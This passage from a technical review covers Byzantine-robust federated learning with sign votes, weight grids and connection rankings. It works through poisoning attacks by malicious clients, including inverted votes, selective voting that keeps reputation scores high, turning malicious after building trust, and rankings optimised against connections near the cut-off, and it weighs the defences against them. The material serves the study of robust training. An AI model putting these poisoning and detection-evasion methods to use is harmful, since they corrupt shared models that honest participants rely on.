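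For 100 honest clients and s = 0.3, this upper limit is 0.4 per cent. If ten of the 100 are attackers who always vote wrongly, s rises to 0.37 and the limit rises to 13 per cent. The true probabilities are much lower, but they also rise with the share of attackers.

### Convergence of sign votes under attack

A well-known result appears to promise more. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, proved that training converges for any attacker share α below one half. Their server moves each weight by a fixed step in the direction that most clients' gradient signs favour. Let G be the sum of the absolute gradient entries, averaged over all rounds; it reaches zero when no small change to the weights can lower the error. The theorem states that

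G² ≤ (4/√N) · [ S / ((1 − 2α)·√M) + D ]²

N is the number of examples that each client has processed, S measures the noise in the gradient from one example, and D depends on the curvature of the error and on how far training has to lower it. The attackers' share α affects only the factor 1/(1 − 2α), which is 1.25 at 10 per cent, 2.5 at 30 per cent, 5 at 40 per cent and 50 at 49 per cent. Extra clients can compensate, because the noise also shrinks with √M. At a 30 per cent share, 6.25 times as many clients give the same limit as having no attackers. For any fixed share below one half, the limit goes to zero as N grows.

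The proof relies on several strong assumptions.

- **The same data everywhere.** Every client's gradient must equal the true one on average, which fails if clients hold different kinds of data.
- **Symmetric noise with a single peak.** Otherwise, signs show the bias described earlier. In Bernstein and colleagues' example, a gradient entry is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, so its mean is positive but the vote usually goes the other way.
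- **Large batches.** Each client must use as many examples per step as there are rounds, so 1,000 rounds require 1,000 examples at every step. This makes the honest noise shrink as training gets longer. The permanent error that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for defences without memory is proportional to the variance of that noise, so it shrinks too.
- **Blind attackers.** An attacker may multiply its gradient by any numbers, but must choose them before seeing the gradient. It can therefore enlarge, randomise or invert its message.

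Blindness matters because a client that inverts its own noisy gradient also inverts its mistakes. If honest clients vote wrongly with probability 0.3, the inverter votes correctly with probability 0.3. With 40 per cent inverters, the expected share of wrong votes is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, and the correct sign still wins on average. If the attackers know the correct sign and always vote against it, the share rises to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58, and the correct sign loses on average. The theorem also excludes a client that votes −1 in every round whatever its data, because such a client would have to see the sign of its gradient before deciding whether to flip it. The theorem therefore does not cover PoisonedFL's strategy of repeating one string of signs throughout training.

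The 2018 experiments stayed within these limits. Seven cloud machines trained a large photograph classifier and voted after every step, with up to three of them inverting their signs. The network still learned when three did so, although Bernstein and colleagues had to lower the learning rate to stabilise it. They also compared the vote with Multi-Krum, configured for two attackers, on a smaller photograph task. Multi-Krum collapsed when there were more than two attackers, while the vote degraded gradually. The same voting rule has done worse in more recent tests on uneven data, and it did not converge in any configuration in the 2025 photograph experiments of Lan and colleagues.

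### Weighting votes by past agreement

In Byzantine-FedVote, the second version of Yue and colleagues' method, the server gives less weight to clients that often disagree with the majority.

1. It computes the share of +1 votes for every weight, counting client k's vote with a weight λ_k instead of 1/M. The clients start the next round from these shares.
2. It takes a plain, unweighted majority on every weight and treats the result as correct.
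3. It scores each client by the fraction c_k of the network's weights on which the client matched the majority.
4. It smooths the score over rounds: new ν_k = β·(old ν_k) + (1 − β)·c_k, with β = 0.5 in the experiments.
5. It sets λ_k for the next round to ν_k divided by the sum of all clients' smoothed scores.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 clients invert their votes, so that they match the majority on 20 per cent of the model weights while honest clients match it on 80 per cent. Once the scores settle, the attackers hold 20 × 0.2 / (20 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.8) = 6 per cent of the total vote instead of 20 per cent. Attackers who oppose the majority on every model weight lose half their score each round.

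The main test divided CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, unevenly among 31 clients, up to 15 of them malicious. The attackers inverted their weights, trained on false labels, or sent random values. Under all three attacks, Byzantine-FedVote lost less than 7 percentage points of accuracy and did better than the median of each weight, Krum and signSGD. It also lost almost no accuracy against attackers who sent the opposite of the aggregate, the attack under which plain FedVote failed. These are early results, from 2021 and 2022, and the comparison with Krum is not quite fair with 15 attackers, because Krum's guarantee for 31 clients covers at most 14.

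The result with 15 attackers is surprisingly good. If they all vote against the honest majority, that majority wins only when all 16 honest clients agree. The scores can favour honest clients only if unanimous agreement among them is common across the network. FedVote's training encourages this agreement by moving weights towards −1 and +1.

All of these attacks also lower a client's agreement across the whole network, which is what the score measures. A selective attacker would do better. Suppose the 20 attackers among 100 clients vote with the majority on 90 per cent of the weights and against it on the 10 per cent that matter to them. They can largely predict the majority from the vote shares that the server sends out. Their score is 0.9, higher than the honest clients' 0.8, and their share of the voting weight rises from 20 to 22 per cent.

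Park and Lee (2024), in *SignSGD with Federated Defense*, also weight votes by past agreement, but their weights can be negative. If a client has disagreed with the outcome in a fraction p of past votes, its vote counts with weight

ln((1 − p)/p)

This is 1.39 for p = 0.2, zero for p = 0.5 and −1.39 for p = 0.8. The server therefore reverses the votes of a client that usually inverts them, and can use the information in them. With 15 clients, accuracy under inversion stayed almost the same as without an attack as long as the attackers were a minority, but training failed with nine attackers. The most damaging choice for a minority is to flip each sign with probability one half, because such votes contain no information. The model could still learn when 12 of the 15 clients did this, since random votes largely cancel.

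Both methods require access to individual votes, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation, and both judge clients by the outcome of the vote. That outcome can be wrong if the server samples clients, because *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that some rounds may have a malicious majority even when attackers are a minority overall. If 30 per cent of a large pool are attackers and the server samples ten clients per round, attackers are a majority in about 5 per cent of rounds, and the probability of at least one such round in 100 is 99 per cent. In these rounds, attackers can gain reputation while honest clients lose it. Yue and colleagues avoided the problem by having all 31 clients take part in every round.

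### Attackers who behave well at first

An attacker can also build up a good score before it attacks. Under Byzantine-FedVote with β = 0.5, a client that starts voting against the majority on every weight has its full influence in the first round, half in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on, which adds up to two rounds of normal influence. In general, the total is 1/(1 − β) rounds, or ten if β = 0.9.

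A short memory limits this kind of betrayal, but it also lets an attacker regain influence quickly. If β = 0.5 and honest clients score 0.8, a client that alternates each round between attacking and voting honestly has about two thirds of an honest client's influence when it attacks. With β = 0.9, it has about half. Park and Lee's negative weights allow the opposite attack. A client inverts its votes until its weight becomes negative, then votes honestly, which does harm until the server corrects its estimate.

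Scores that take more past rounds into account can be slow to react. In an early simulation in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021), a client turned malicious at round 100. Its reputation dropped quickly at first but reached the level of the other malicious clients only around round 260. For this reason, *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines several measures of behaviour into one reputation. It also proposes an attack that mixes honest updates with a small, persistent drift, so that no single round looks suspicious. On a two-value grid, an attacker could get a similar effect by voting honestly on most weights and always voting the same way on a few.

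### Honest clients with unusual data

A score based on agreement also reduces the influence of honest clients whose data differ from everyone else's. If such a client matches the majority on 60 per cent of the weights and the others match it on 80 per cent, the client has three quarters of their influence. This is milder than exclusion, but the client's votes may still have no effect on the result of the majority vote.

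*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which three clients train a single weight x, and their data favour the values 1, 2 and 10. Minimising the average squared distance would give the mean, 4.33. If each client votes only on whether to raise or lower x, x settles at 2, the median. The third client could prefer 1,000 instead of 10 without changing the outcome. Voting therefore limits the influence of an honest client with rare data in the same way as it limits an attacker's. The paper also proves that, in general, the true gradient might not shrink below the gap between the clients' median and mean gradients.

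Their remedy is to add random noise to each client's value before taking its sign. With enough symmetric noise, the expected median approaches the mean, though the result becomes noisier. Stochastic rounding to two values has a similar effect, because it is equivalent to adding a random number between −a and +a and then taking the sign. The client with the value 10 now votes upwards more consistently than the others vote downwards.

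This gives attackers more influence too. The table extends the example with a range of 10 and two attackers who always vote to lower x. It lists the point where upward and downward pressure balance.

| Rule | Three honest clients | With two attackers added |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of exact signs | 2 | 1 |
| Majority after stochastic rounding | 4.2 | −2.7 |
| Average after stochastic rounding | 4.3 | −3.5 |

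With exact signs, a minority of attackers cannot push x below every honest client's target, because all the honest clients would then vote to raise it. With stochastic rounding, x comes close to the mean of the targets when every client is honest, but two attackers can push it well outside the range of honest targets.

Honest clients of any size can lose influence. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested medians and related rules on continuous updates from groups of four to six hospitals. Rules that ignored data size discounted whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. For heart disease this was the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 6 per cent of the training data, but for breast cancer and skin images the larger contributors tended to lose influence. When the largest skin-image centre turned malicious, the loss of its honest data reduced accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4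 points under these rules, while its attack reduced it by only another 2.3 to 3.8. Weighting by data size creates a different problem. This centre held 53 per cent of the images, so it determined every weighted median by itself and would also decide every weighted majority vote.

Filters that reject whole messages can penalise unusual clients more than reducing their voting weight does. In tests in *FUSE* (2026), a filter based on the length of updates rejected 22 to 36 per cent of submissions from the honest clients for which the model performed worst, and up to 92 per cent under one attack. The paper's own filter rejected at most 10 per cent of these clients' submissions while removing at least 86 per cent of malicious ones, so the trade-off between blocking attacks and keeping honest submissions depends heavily on the filter's design.

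### Estimating the mean from random bits

PRoBit+, the one-bit update grid that Lan and colleagues published in July 2025, still targets the mean, even though this gives attackers extra influence. It also lets each client keep a personal model, so clients with unusual data can differ from the shared model, though local training adds a penalty for moving away from it.

Clients round each change stochastically to −b or +b, where b is the range, and send the choice as one bit. The server then asks which mean change θ would make the bits it received most likely. Since each bit stands for +b with probability 1/2 + θ/(2b), the likelihood when N of the M clients choose +b is

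(1/2 + θ/(2b))^N · (1/2 − θ/(2b))^(M − N)

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives N·(b − θ) = (M − N)·(b + θ), which leads to the vote-counting rule given earlier:

θ = b·(2N − M)/M

This maximum-likelihood estimate is the average of the messages, with each bit read as −b or +b. If 60 of 100 clients vote for an increase and b is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.002. A majority vote with the same step would raise it by 0.01, whether 60 clients or all 100 voted for the increase.

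The robustness theorem is the earlier limit on total distance, 2α‖b‖, where α is the attacker share and ‖b‖ is the length of the vector of ranges. For a million weights, each with a range of 0.01, and an attacker share of 10 per cent, the limit is 2. Rounding by 100 honest clients adds an error with a typical length of up to 1.

A fixed range cuts off large changes early in training and is too coarse later, so Lan and colleagues adjust it. Each client sends one extra bit to report whether its training error rose or fell. If most report a fall, the server widens the range by 1 per cent; if most report a rise, it narrows the range by 2 per cent. Attackers can decide the result whenever they outnumber the margin between the honest clients' votes. If they forced a majority for a fall in every round, they would double both the range and their own influence in 70 rounds.

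Without attackers, PRoBit+ was nearly as accurate as ordinary federated averaging. On photographs, it was about 1 percentage point less accurate with ten clients and 3 points less with 50. The table shows accuracy in per cent when 10 per cent of clients were malicious, with PRoBit+'s range fixed at 0.01 and its privacy setting off.

| Task and attack | PRoBit+ | Majority vote on signs | Geometric median | Averaging |
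|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, random values | 78.2 | 76.5 | 85.3 | 10.0 |
| Clothing, honest update times −5 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 85.1 | 49.4 |
| Clothing, updates made to sum to zero | 42.0 | 42.3 | 76.1 | 10.4 |
| Clothing, copies of one honest update | 67.7 | 59.5 | 79.9 | 85.3 |
| Photographs, random values | 57.7 | 10.5 | 63.1 | 14.5 |
| Photographs, honest update times −5 | 51.1 | 15.7 | 64.2 | 37.8 |
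| Photographs, updates made to sum to zero | 49.0 | 19.9 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| Photographs, copies of one honest update | 56.7 | 10.7 | 63.9 | 64.0 |

On photographs, PRoBit+ did far better than the majority vote, and it stayed ahead of the other one-bit methods as Lan and colleagues varied the share of attackers. On clothing images, PRoBit+ and the majority vote performed almost equally well, except against copied updates.

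The algebra explains much of this pattern. Random values become random bits, which mostly cancel. Attackers who multiply an honest update by −5 reduce the expected change from h to 0.9h − 0.5h = 0.4h, as long as no value exceeds the range, so training slows but keeps its direction. To make all updates sum to zero, each attacker has to send −9h. If the attackers round this value like everyone else, it fits within the range only when h is below about 0.0011, so they stop those weights completely but can only slow the others. This zero-sum attack was the most damaging one on PRoBit+ in both tasks. The tests did not include a stronger attack, in which attackers always send the extreme value opposite in sign to the honest mean. This would reverse the changes to weights below that threshold instead of stopping them.

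## Rankings instead of weights, and attacks on close decisions

On a two-value grid, averaging and majority voting both fail first on weights where honest clients favour one value by only a small margin. Federated Rank Learning (FRL), which Mozaffari and colleagues introduced in 2021, has a similar weakness, although its clients send rankings instead of weights. They rank the connections of a network whose weights stay at fixed random values, and the server uses the rankings to decide which connections to keep.

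This can work because a large random network contains smaller networks that classify images well, although nobody has trained their weights. Training only has to find one of them. In the version that performed best, every weight in a layer is either +σ or −σ, chosen at random, where σ is a constant for that layer. The finished model therefore contains only the values −σ, 0 and +σ, like a model on a three-value weight grid. But each connection can only have its own random value, or zero if the server drops it.

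### One round of ranking

All clients build the same random network from a shared seed. A round then goes as follows.

1. The server sends its current ranking of the connections in each layer, from least to most important.
2. Each client gives every connection a score, in an order that matches the ranking.
3. The client trains the scores on its own data. It runs the network with only the k per cent of connections that have the highest scores, and raises a connection's score if including it would reduce the error.
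4. The client sorts the connections by their new scores and sends the order to the server.
5. The server adds up the places that the clients gave each connection, counting 0 for the least important, and sorts the totals. This gives the next ranking, and the top k per cent of each layer form the shared model.

Mozaffari and colleagues call the last step a majority vote, but it adds up places in the rankings, which is closer to averaging. In elections, this method is called a Borda count.

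Their worked example has three clients and a layer of six connections, of which the model keeps three. The letters replace the numbering in the original.

| Connection | Place from client 1 | Places from clients 2 and 3 added | Total | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| B | 5 | 7 | 12 | yes |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | no |
| D | 3 | 8 | 11 | yes |
| E | 0 | 8 | 8 | no |
| F | 4 | 5 | 9 | yes |

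The cut-off falls between F, with 9, and E, with 8.

Suppose client 1 is malicious. It cannot get A into the model, because even the top place would only raise A's total to 6, while B, D and E already have 7, 8 and 8 from the other two clients. The same holds for C. But if client 1 swaps the places of C and E, E rises to 10 and replaces F.

In a layer of n connections, the places run from 0 to n − 1, so f malicious clients can shift a connection's total by at most f·(n − 1). Its average place then moves by at most a fraction f/M of the full range. The per-weight bound of 2af/M is also a fraction f/M of the grid's width, 2a.

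Rankings also restrict an attacker because only one connection can have the top place, and raising one means lowering others. On a two-value grid, an attacker can send the opposite of its honest value for every weight, whereas reversing a ranking of n connections moves them by n/2 places on average, about half the maximum for a single connection.

Sending enormous numbers doesn't help an attacker either, because the server sorts each message to find the places, and sorting any n numbers gives the places from 0 to n − 1. The server cannot sort individual messages under ordinary secure aggregation.

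### The early results

Mozaffari and colleagues divided three image sets unevenly among clients, with 3,400 clients for the handwritten characters and 1,000 for each of the other two sets. Twenty-five clients took part in each of the 2,000 rounds. The malicious clients reversed an honest ranking, which the paper describes as the worst case for FRL. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Averaging, no attackers | FRL, no attackers | FRL, 10% malicious | FRL, 20% malicious | Multi-Krum, 20% malicious |
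|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| Photographs | 85.4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 25.6 |
| Handwritten characters | 85.8 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 65.8 | 23.7 |

FRL lost almost no accuracy when there were no attackers, and far less than Multi-Krum when there were. Its accuracy depended heavily on the choice of random weights, and was 63.6 per cent on photographs when the weights came from a common bell-shaped distribution instead of ±σ. Accuracy also fell when clients sent only the top half of their rankings and the server counted the remaining places as zero. On photographs, it was then 77.6 per cent without attackers and 41.7 per cent with 10 per cent malicious clients.

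Each defence in this comparison faced a different attack. Multi-Krum faced an attack that two of FRL's three authors, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, had optimised against defences of its kind. FRL faced only the reversed ranking, so the comparison is fair only if reversal is the strongest attack on FRL.

### Why reversal is a weak attack

A simple case shows that it isn't. Suppose all honest clients send the same ranking, and a connection has place x in it. The attackers reverse the ranking, so they put it at place n − 1 − x. Its total is

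(M − f)·x + f·(n − 1 − x) = (M − 2f)·x + f·(n − 1)

This still increases with x as long as the attackers are a minority. The totals move closer together, but their order stays the same, so the server keeps the same connections.

Attackers do better by targeting connections near the cut-off. Take a layer of 100 connections, of which the model keeps 50, with 20 honest clients and five attackers. A connection at place 55 in every honest ranking has an honest total of 1,100. If the attackers all put it last, its total stays at 1,100. A connection at place 45 has an honest total of only 900, but overtakes the first if the attackers all put it at place 41 or higher. By raising a few such connections, the attackers can push the connection at place 55 out of the model, even though all 20 honest clients ranked it in the top half.

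This example also undermines the original proof of robustness. Mozaffari and colleagues analysed a simpler rule, in which each client votes yes or no on a connection and the server keeps it if more than half vote yes. Let p be the probability that an honest client votes for a good connection. The attackers invert the votes that their own data suggest, so the expected share of yes votes is

q = p + (f/M)·(1 − 2p)

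and, when q is above one half, the probability that the server drops the connection is at most

√(M·p·(1 − p)) / (2M·(q − 1/2))

With 25 clients and a 20 per cent attacker share, this limit is 8 per cent for p = 0.95, 22 per cent for p = 0.8 and 82 per cent for p = 0.6. So even under the simpler rule, the guarantee is very weak for connections on which honest clients are nearly evenly split.

Mozaffari and colleagues argued that the limit also applies to the real rule because rankings carry more detail than yes-or-no votes. In the example with 100 connections, p is 1 and the limit is zero, yet the attackers still remove the connection. Yes-or-no voting would have kept it by 20 votes to five. The extra detail lets an attacker give a connection an extreme rank, while honest clients who place it just above the cut-off support it only mildly. Stochastic rounding gives attackers on a two-value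 grid a similar advantage for weights near zero.

### Connections near the cut-off

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned this weakness into an attack in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*. They call a connection vulnerable if its honest total is less than f·(n − 1) from the cut-off, and prove that attackers can't move any other connection across in a single round. A vulnerable connection won't necessarily cross, because attackers who use the top places on some connections can't use them on others.

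If the honest clients agree completely, neighbouring connections have totals that differ by M − f, so the vulnerable zone extends about

f·(n − 1)/(M − f)

places on either side of the cut-off. For one attacker among 25 clients and a cut-off in the middle, that is about 8 per cent of all connections. Gong and colleagues calculated 11 per cent for a digit classifier and 10 per cent for a photograph classifier. At an attacker share of 40 per cent, every connection was vulnerable. Disagreement among honest clients enlarges the zone because it pulls their totals together.

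The attack concentrates the malicious rankings on vulnerable connections and looks for the arrangement that shifts those connections' totals most. It doesn't need the honest clients' messages. In the tests, attackers could identify at least 95 per cent of the vulnerable connections from information malicious clients normally have, including the rankings the server sends out.

The main tests used 1,000 clients, 20 per cent of them malicious, with 25 taking part in each of 500 rounds. All clients had similar data, which should favour the defence because honest clients then agree more. Gong and colleagues measured the attack's impact as the share of the original accuracy that it destroys:

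impact = (accuracy without attack − accuracy under attack) / accuracy without attack × 100%

An attack that halves accuracy has an impact of 50 per cent, whether accuracy started at 98 or 78 per cent. On a task with ten equally common classes, a model that normally reaches 85.3 per cent accuracy would have to fall to about 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, for the impact to reach 88 per cent.

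The next table shows results for plain FRL, as percentages. For each task, the fourth column gives the best of six earlier attacks, one of which is the reversed ranking.

| Task | Accuracy without attack | Impact of reversed ranking | Impact of best earlier attack | Impact of new attack | Accuracy left by new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.6 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 55.8 | 43.6 |
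| Photographs | 85.3 | 14.4 | 49.6 | 71.7 | 24.2 |
| Clothing | 81.1 | 9.6 | 31.2 | 50.8 | 39.9 |
| Handwritten characters | 78.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 55.9 | 34.4 |

FRL looked invulnerable on handwritten digits in 2021. On photographs, even adding random noise to the scores had an impact of 47 per cent, three times that of the supposed worst case.

Gong and colleagues tested eight aggregation rules: plain FRL, and FRL combined with each of seven other defences. Some of these defences discard rankings that look unusual, and others check clients against clean data held by the server. They report an overall impact of 53.23 per cent, 3.7 times that of the earlier attacks as a group. The 32 individual results they list average slightly more, 55.8 per cent. Compared with the best earlier attack on each task, their attack's impact ranged from 1.4 times as large on photographs to 15 times as large on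 digits under plain FRL.

The seven additional defences barely helped, reducing the average impact from 58.5 to 55.4 per cent according to the listed results. With no attackers present, Multi-Krum alone cut accuracy on photographs from 85.3 to 75.0 per cent. On the other four of its eight datasets, the study tested the attack only against plain FRL. The impact there ranged from 47 per cent on a photograph set with 100 classes to 99.8 per cent on a set of purchase records.

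The attack seems to draw its strength from both targeting vulnerable connections and optimising the malicious rankings. On digits, the full attack had an impact of 55.8 per cent. A simplified version that only reversed the order of the vulnerable connections had an impact of 24.8 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for reversing the whole ranking. Another that optimised the rankings without singling out vulnerable connections had an impact of 24.0 per cent.

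Attackers still did serious damage when they made up only 10 per cent of clients, with an impact of 39 per cent on clothing and 65 per cent on photographs. Enrolling more clients while keeping the attacker share fixed made almost no difference, as expected from the bound on totals.

### Defences that look for the attackers

Gong and colleagues also designed a defence against their own attack. For every pair of clients, the server counts how many connections appear in the top k per cent of both rankings. It computes each client's average overlap with the others, sorts the clients into two groups by this average, and discards the group with the lower overlap.

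On photographs, the filter reduced the attack's impact from 71.7 to 65.1 per cent, but it also reduced accuracy without attackers from 85.3 to 75.6 per cent. Accuracy under attack rose only from 24 to 26 per cent on photographs and stayed at about 40 per cent on clothing. The defence failed because honest clients already disagree about connections near the cut-off, so attackers who interfere only there overlap with others about as much as honest clients do. Attackers can blend in further by targeting a narrower band of connections. The filter also discarded roughly a fifth of the honest clients, and training took three times as long on clothing and ten times as long on photographs.

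FLCert, an existing defence with a mathematical guarantee, did no better. On photographs, the attack's impact was 83 per cent when attackers made up 10 per cent of participants and 87 per cent when they made up 20 per cent.

FedDiscrete, by Zhao and colleagues, is designed for cloud-edge systems, in which servers close to the clients share the work with a central cloud. Clients send rankings, as in FRL. The system also measures each client's contribution, partly for fairness to honest participants, and penalises suspected attackers through the updated global ranking it distributes. Zhao and colleagues report significant advantages over other defences and robustness to poisoning, whether clients hold similar or different data.

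A journal accepted that work in August 2024, before Gong and colleagues published their attack in March 2025, so its favourable results are weak evidence of how it handles attacks aimed at the cut-off. A contribution score could help if it identified the attackers, but they can rank most connections honestly, so the score would have to tell them apart from honest clients on the connections where honest clients differ most.

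*Beyond Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes an attack on ranking-based training that holds the model's accuracy near a level the attackers choose, rather than damaging it as much as possible. Once the model reaches that level, the attackers submit rankings that widen the gap at the cut-off, so connections stop crossing it and the model stops improving. This may arouse less suspicion than a collapse in accuracy.

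### What carries over to weight grids

The limit of f·(n − 1) is the same for every connection in a layer, but it protects only those far enough from the cut-off. A weight grid also has the same bound for every weight, but on a grid of −1 and +1, attackers with a 20 per cent share can reverse the sign of any weight whose honest mean is within 0.25 of zero. If the honest means were spread evenly between −1 and +1, that would be a quarter of all weights.

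Applying these results to weight grids is an inference, because Gong and colleagues tested rankings, not rounded weights. Attackers would probably gain less from concentrating on close decisions on a grid than in a ranking. In a ranking, they have to choose where to use the extreme places. On a two-value grid, each weight is a separate decision, so attackers who oppose the honest majority everywhere already reverse every sign they can. They would need to be selective mainly to avoid detection, for example by a reputation system.

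The aggregation rule also matters. FRL keeps or drops each connection, so a small shift at the cut-off has a large effect. A majority vote on a two-value grid is just as abrupt, but a plain average changes gradually unless the server or the clients later round it to −1 or +1.

It is also unclear how much harm the reversed weights would do. In FRL, the attack on digits replaced only about 30 per cent of the selected connections but cut accuracy by more than half, even though honest clients rate connections near the cut-off as about equally useful. A weight whose mean across honest clients is near zero may hardly affect the model, in which case reversing it is harmless. But clients with different data may instead need opposite values for that weight, and then a few attackers can decide which clients the model serves.

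## What discretisation costs in accuracy

Restricting weights to a grid affects training even when every client is honest. Rounding adds noise to the average in each round. The finished model may be unable to express a good solution because its weights can take only a few values. Training may also need more rounds to reach the same accuracy. No single remedy works equally well for all three problems.

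| Cost | More clients per round | More values on the grid | Training suited to the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding noise in the average | Falls in proportion to 1/√M | Falls in proportion to 1/(k − 1) | Falls as weights settle on grid values |
| Few values in the finished model | No effect | Falls | Falls, but may not vanish |
| Slower training | Helps if noise is the cause | Helps if noise is the cause | Can make it worse |

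The model loses expressiveness only if its final weights have to lie on the grid. If the server keeps the averages instead, each weight can take many more values. When every client sends −1 or +1, 31 clients give 32 possible averages and 1,000 clients give 1,001. In FedVote, only the final compact model has to lie on the grid.

### FedVote with two and three values

Yue and colleagues tested FedVote with binary weights (−1 and +1) and ternary weights (−1, 0 and +1). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

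| Task | Data across clients | Binary | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Even | 91.1 | 91.9 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Uneven | 88.3 | 89.4 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Even | 80.5 | 82.5 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Uneven | 74.6 | 77.6 |

The third value helps most on photographs with uneven data, where it adds 3 percentage points for one extra bit per weight.

We can't tell from these figures how much accuracy is lost by using the grid, because Yue and colleagues give no result for ordinary federated averaging after the same number of rounds. They compare the two methods only when clients have uploaded the same amount of data. On photographs divided unevenly among clients, FedVote was 25 to 30 percentage points more accurate once clients had uploaded between 1.5 and 4.7 gigabytes. Messages in ordinary averaging are 32 times as large, so it had completed only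 about one round for every 32 of FedVote's. The comparison is a good reason to use FedVote on a slow connection, but it is little help in judging accuracy where bandwidth is plentiful.

Yue and colleagues' test of different tanh factors on clothing images isolates the accuracy lost in the final rounding. They also ran it on uneven data. The table shows accuracy after 20 rounds with the continuous squashed weights and with their binary versions.

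| Factor | Even data, continuous | Even data, binary | Uneven data, continuous | Uneven data, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 83.3 |
| 1.5 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| 2.5 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| 10 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 85.0 | 84.6 |

On both even and uneven data, a steeper curve narrows the rounding gap but slows training. Training lasted only 20 rounds, so longer training might recover some of the accuracy lost with a steep curve. The rounding gap is wider on uneven data, probably because when clients train a weight towards opposite values, the average is near zero, far from both permitted values.

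The convergence proof for FedVote has the same trade-off. If rounding has the same variance σ² in each of K rounds, it adds a term proportional to √K·σ²/M to the error bound, where M is the number of clients. This term grows with K because the proof uses smaller learning steps for longer training, while each rounding adds as much noise as before. The bound is therefore useful for long training only if the noise shrinks, as it does when weights settle near −1 and +1. A steeper curve makes the weights settle faster but enlarges another term in the bound.

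### Comparisons with full precision

*FedBiF* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares finer weight grids with a full-precision baseline under the same conditions. Each weight has 8 or 16 permitted values (three or four bits), but clients send only one of those bits per round.

1. The server rounds the shared model to the grid and sends it out.
2. Each client trains one bit of every weight, for example the second, and leaves the others as they are. Behind each trained bit is a hidden continuous number, and the bit is 1 when that number is positive.
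3. The clients send the trained bits. The server combines them with the unchanged bits and averages the resulting weights.
4. The next round trains the next bit.

With CIFAR-10 photographs spread evenly across 100 clients, ten of which took part in each of 200 rounds, FedBiF reached 77.4 per cent accuracy and ordinary averaging reached 78.1 per cent. FedBiF was slightly more accurate than ordinary averaging on four other image sets. Sending only the signs of the updates, which also takes one bit per weight, gave 67.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and lost 2 to 6 points on the other sets.

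Li and colleagues also varied the number of permitted values on CIFAR-10.

| Values per weight | Even data | Uneven class shares | Three of ten classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75.0 | 66.6 | 58.2 |
| 16 | 77.4 | 69.9 | 64.8 |
| 32 | 78.1 | 69.9 | 65.8 |
| 64 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 66.2 |
| Continuous | 78.1 | 70.1 | 64.5 |

In Li and colleagues' comparison, restricting weights to sixteen values barely reduced accuracy. Eight values reduced it by 3 points when data was spread evenly across clients and by 6 points when each client held only three classes. The accompanying theorem, which covers a version that trains all bits at once, includes an error term that further training does not remove and that shrinks nearly fourfold with each extra bit. The loss in accuracy should therefore grow fastest on the coarsest grids. The comparison did not include two-value (one-bit) weights, but Li and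 colleagues write that these significantly reduce what a model can express.

Sending less can also improve accuracy. When clients trained all four bits in every round, accuracy on the most uneven data fell from 64.8 to 59.4 per cent. Li and colleagues suspect that clients overfit their own data when they can train more bits.

An early result for three-value grids is more encouraging. *Ternary Compression for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (2020) reports 86.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ternary weights, compared with 85.7 per cent for ordinary averaging. The setting was easy, because all ten clients took part in every round and held similar data. Two-value and three-value grids have had little attention since. The survey *Quantization in Federated Learning* (2026) lists two methods under binary or ternary compression and 29 under fixed precision.

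### Rounding after training

FedVote and FedBiF train weights for the grid, whereas rounding ordinary weights after training can ruin accuracy. In *Federated Lightweight Fine-Tuning*, Achanta and Reed (2026) tested rounding with eight clients and a network of 11.2 million weights, already trained to sort photographs into 100 classes. Averaging reached 75.1 per cent accuracy with 32-bit weights and 74.8 per cent with eight bits, but only 1.1 per cent with four bits (16 values per weight), which is no better than guessing. FedBiF used the same type of network, photographs and number of values, and lost no accuracy against its own baseline. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the starting model, but a gap this large suggests that training for the grid matters more than the number of values.

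The collapse may come from choosing a range that fits only the largest weights. Suppose the largest weight in a layer has magnitude 0.5 and most of the others have magnitudes around 0.02. Sixteen evenly spaced values from −0.5 to 0.5 are 0.067 apart, so rounding to the nearest value sends most positive weights to one grid value and most negative weights to another, which erases the differences in size within each group.

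Rounding updates loses less accuracy than rounding weights, because updates span a smaller range. *Quantization Impact on the Accuracy and Communication Efficiency Trade-off in Federated Learning* (2026) tested rounded gradients in models that predict how long aircraft engines will last. Rounding to four bits made no detectable difference to accuracy, but rounding to two bits raised the average error by 8.6 per cent on one dataset. According to the paper, spreading the data evenly across clients made rounding look better than it was.

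### Choosing the range and the number of values

A defender wants a small range a, because the per-weight bound 2af/M grows with it. Suppose that honest training produces weights that, before rounding, follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that ten of 100 clients are malicious. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the rounding noise in the average of 100 honest messages, calculated for a weight of zero on the two-value grid and for the worst case on the 16-value grid.

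| Range | Weights outside the range | Per-weight bound | Noise, 2 values | Noise, 16 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
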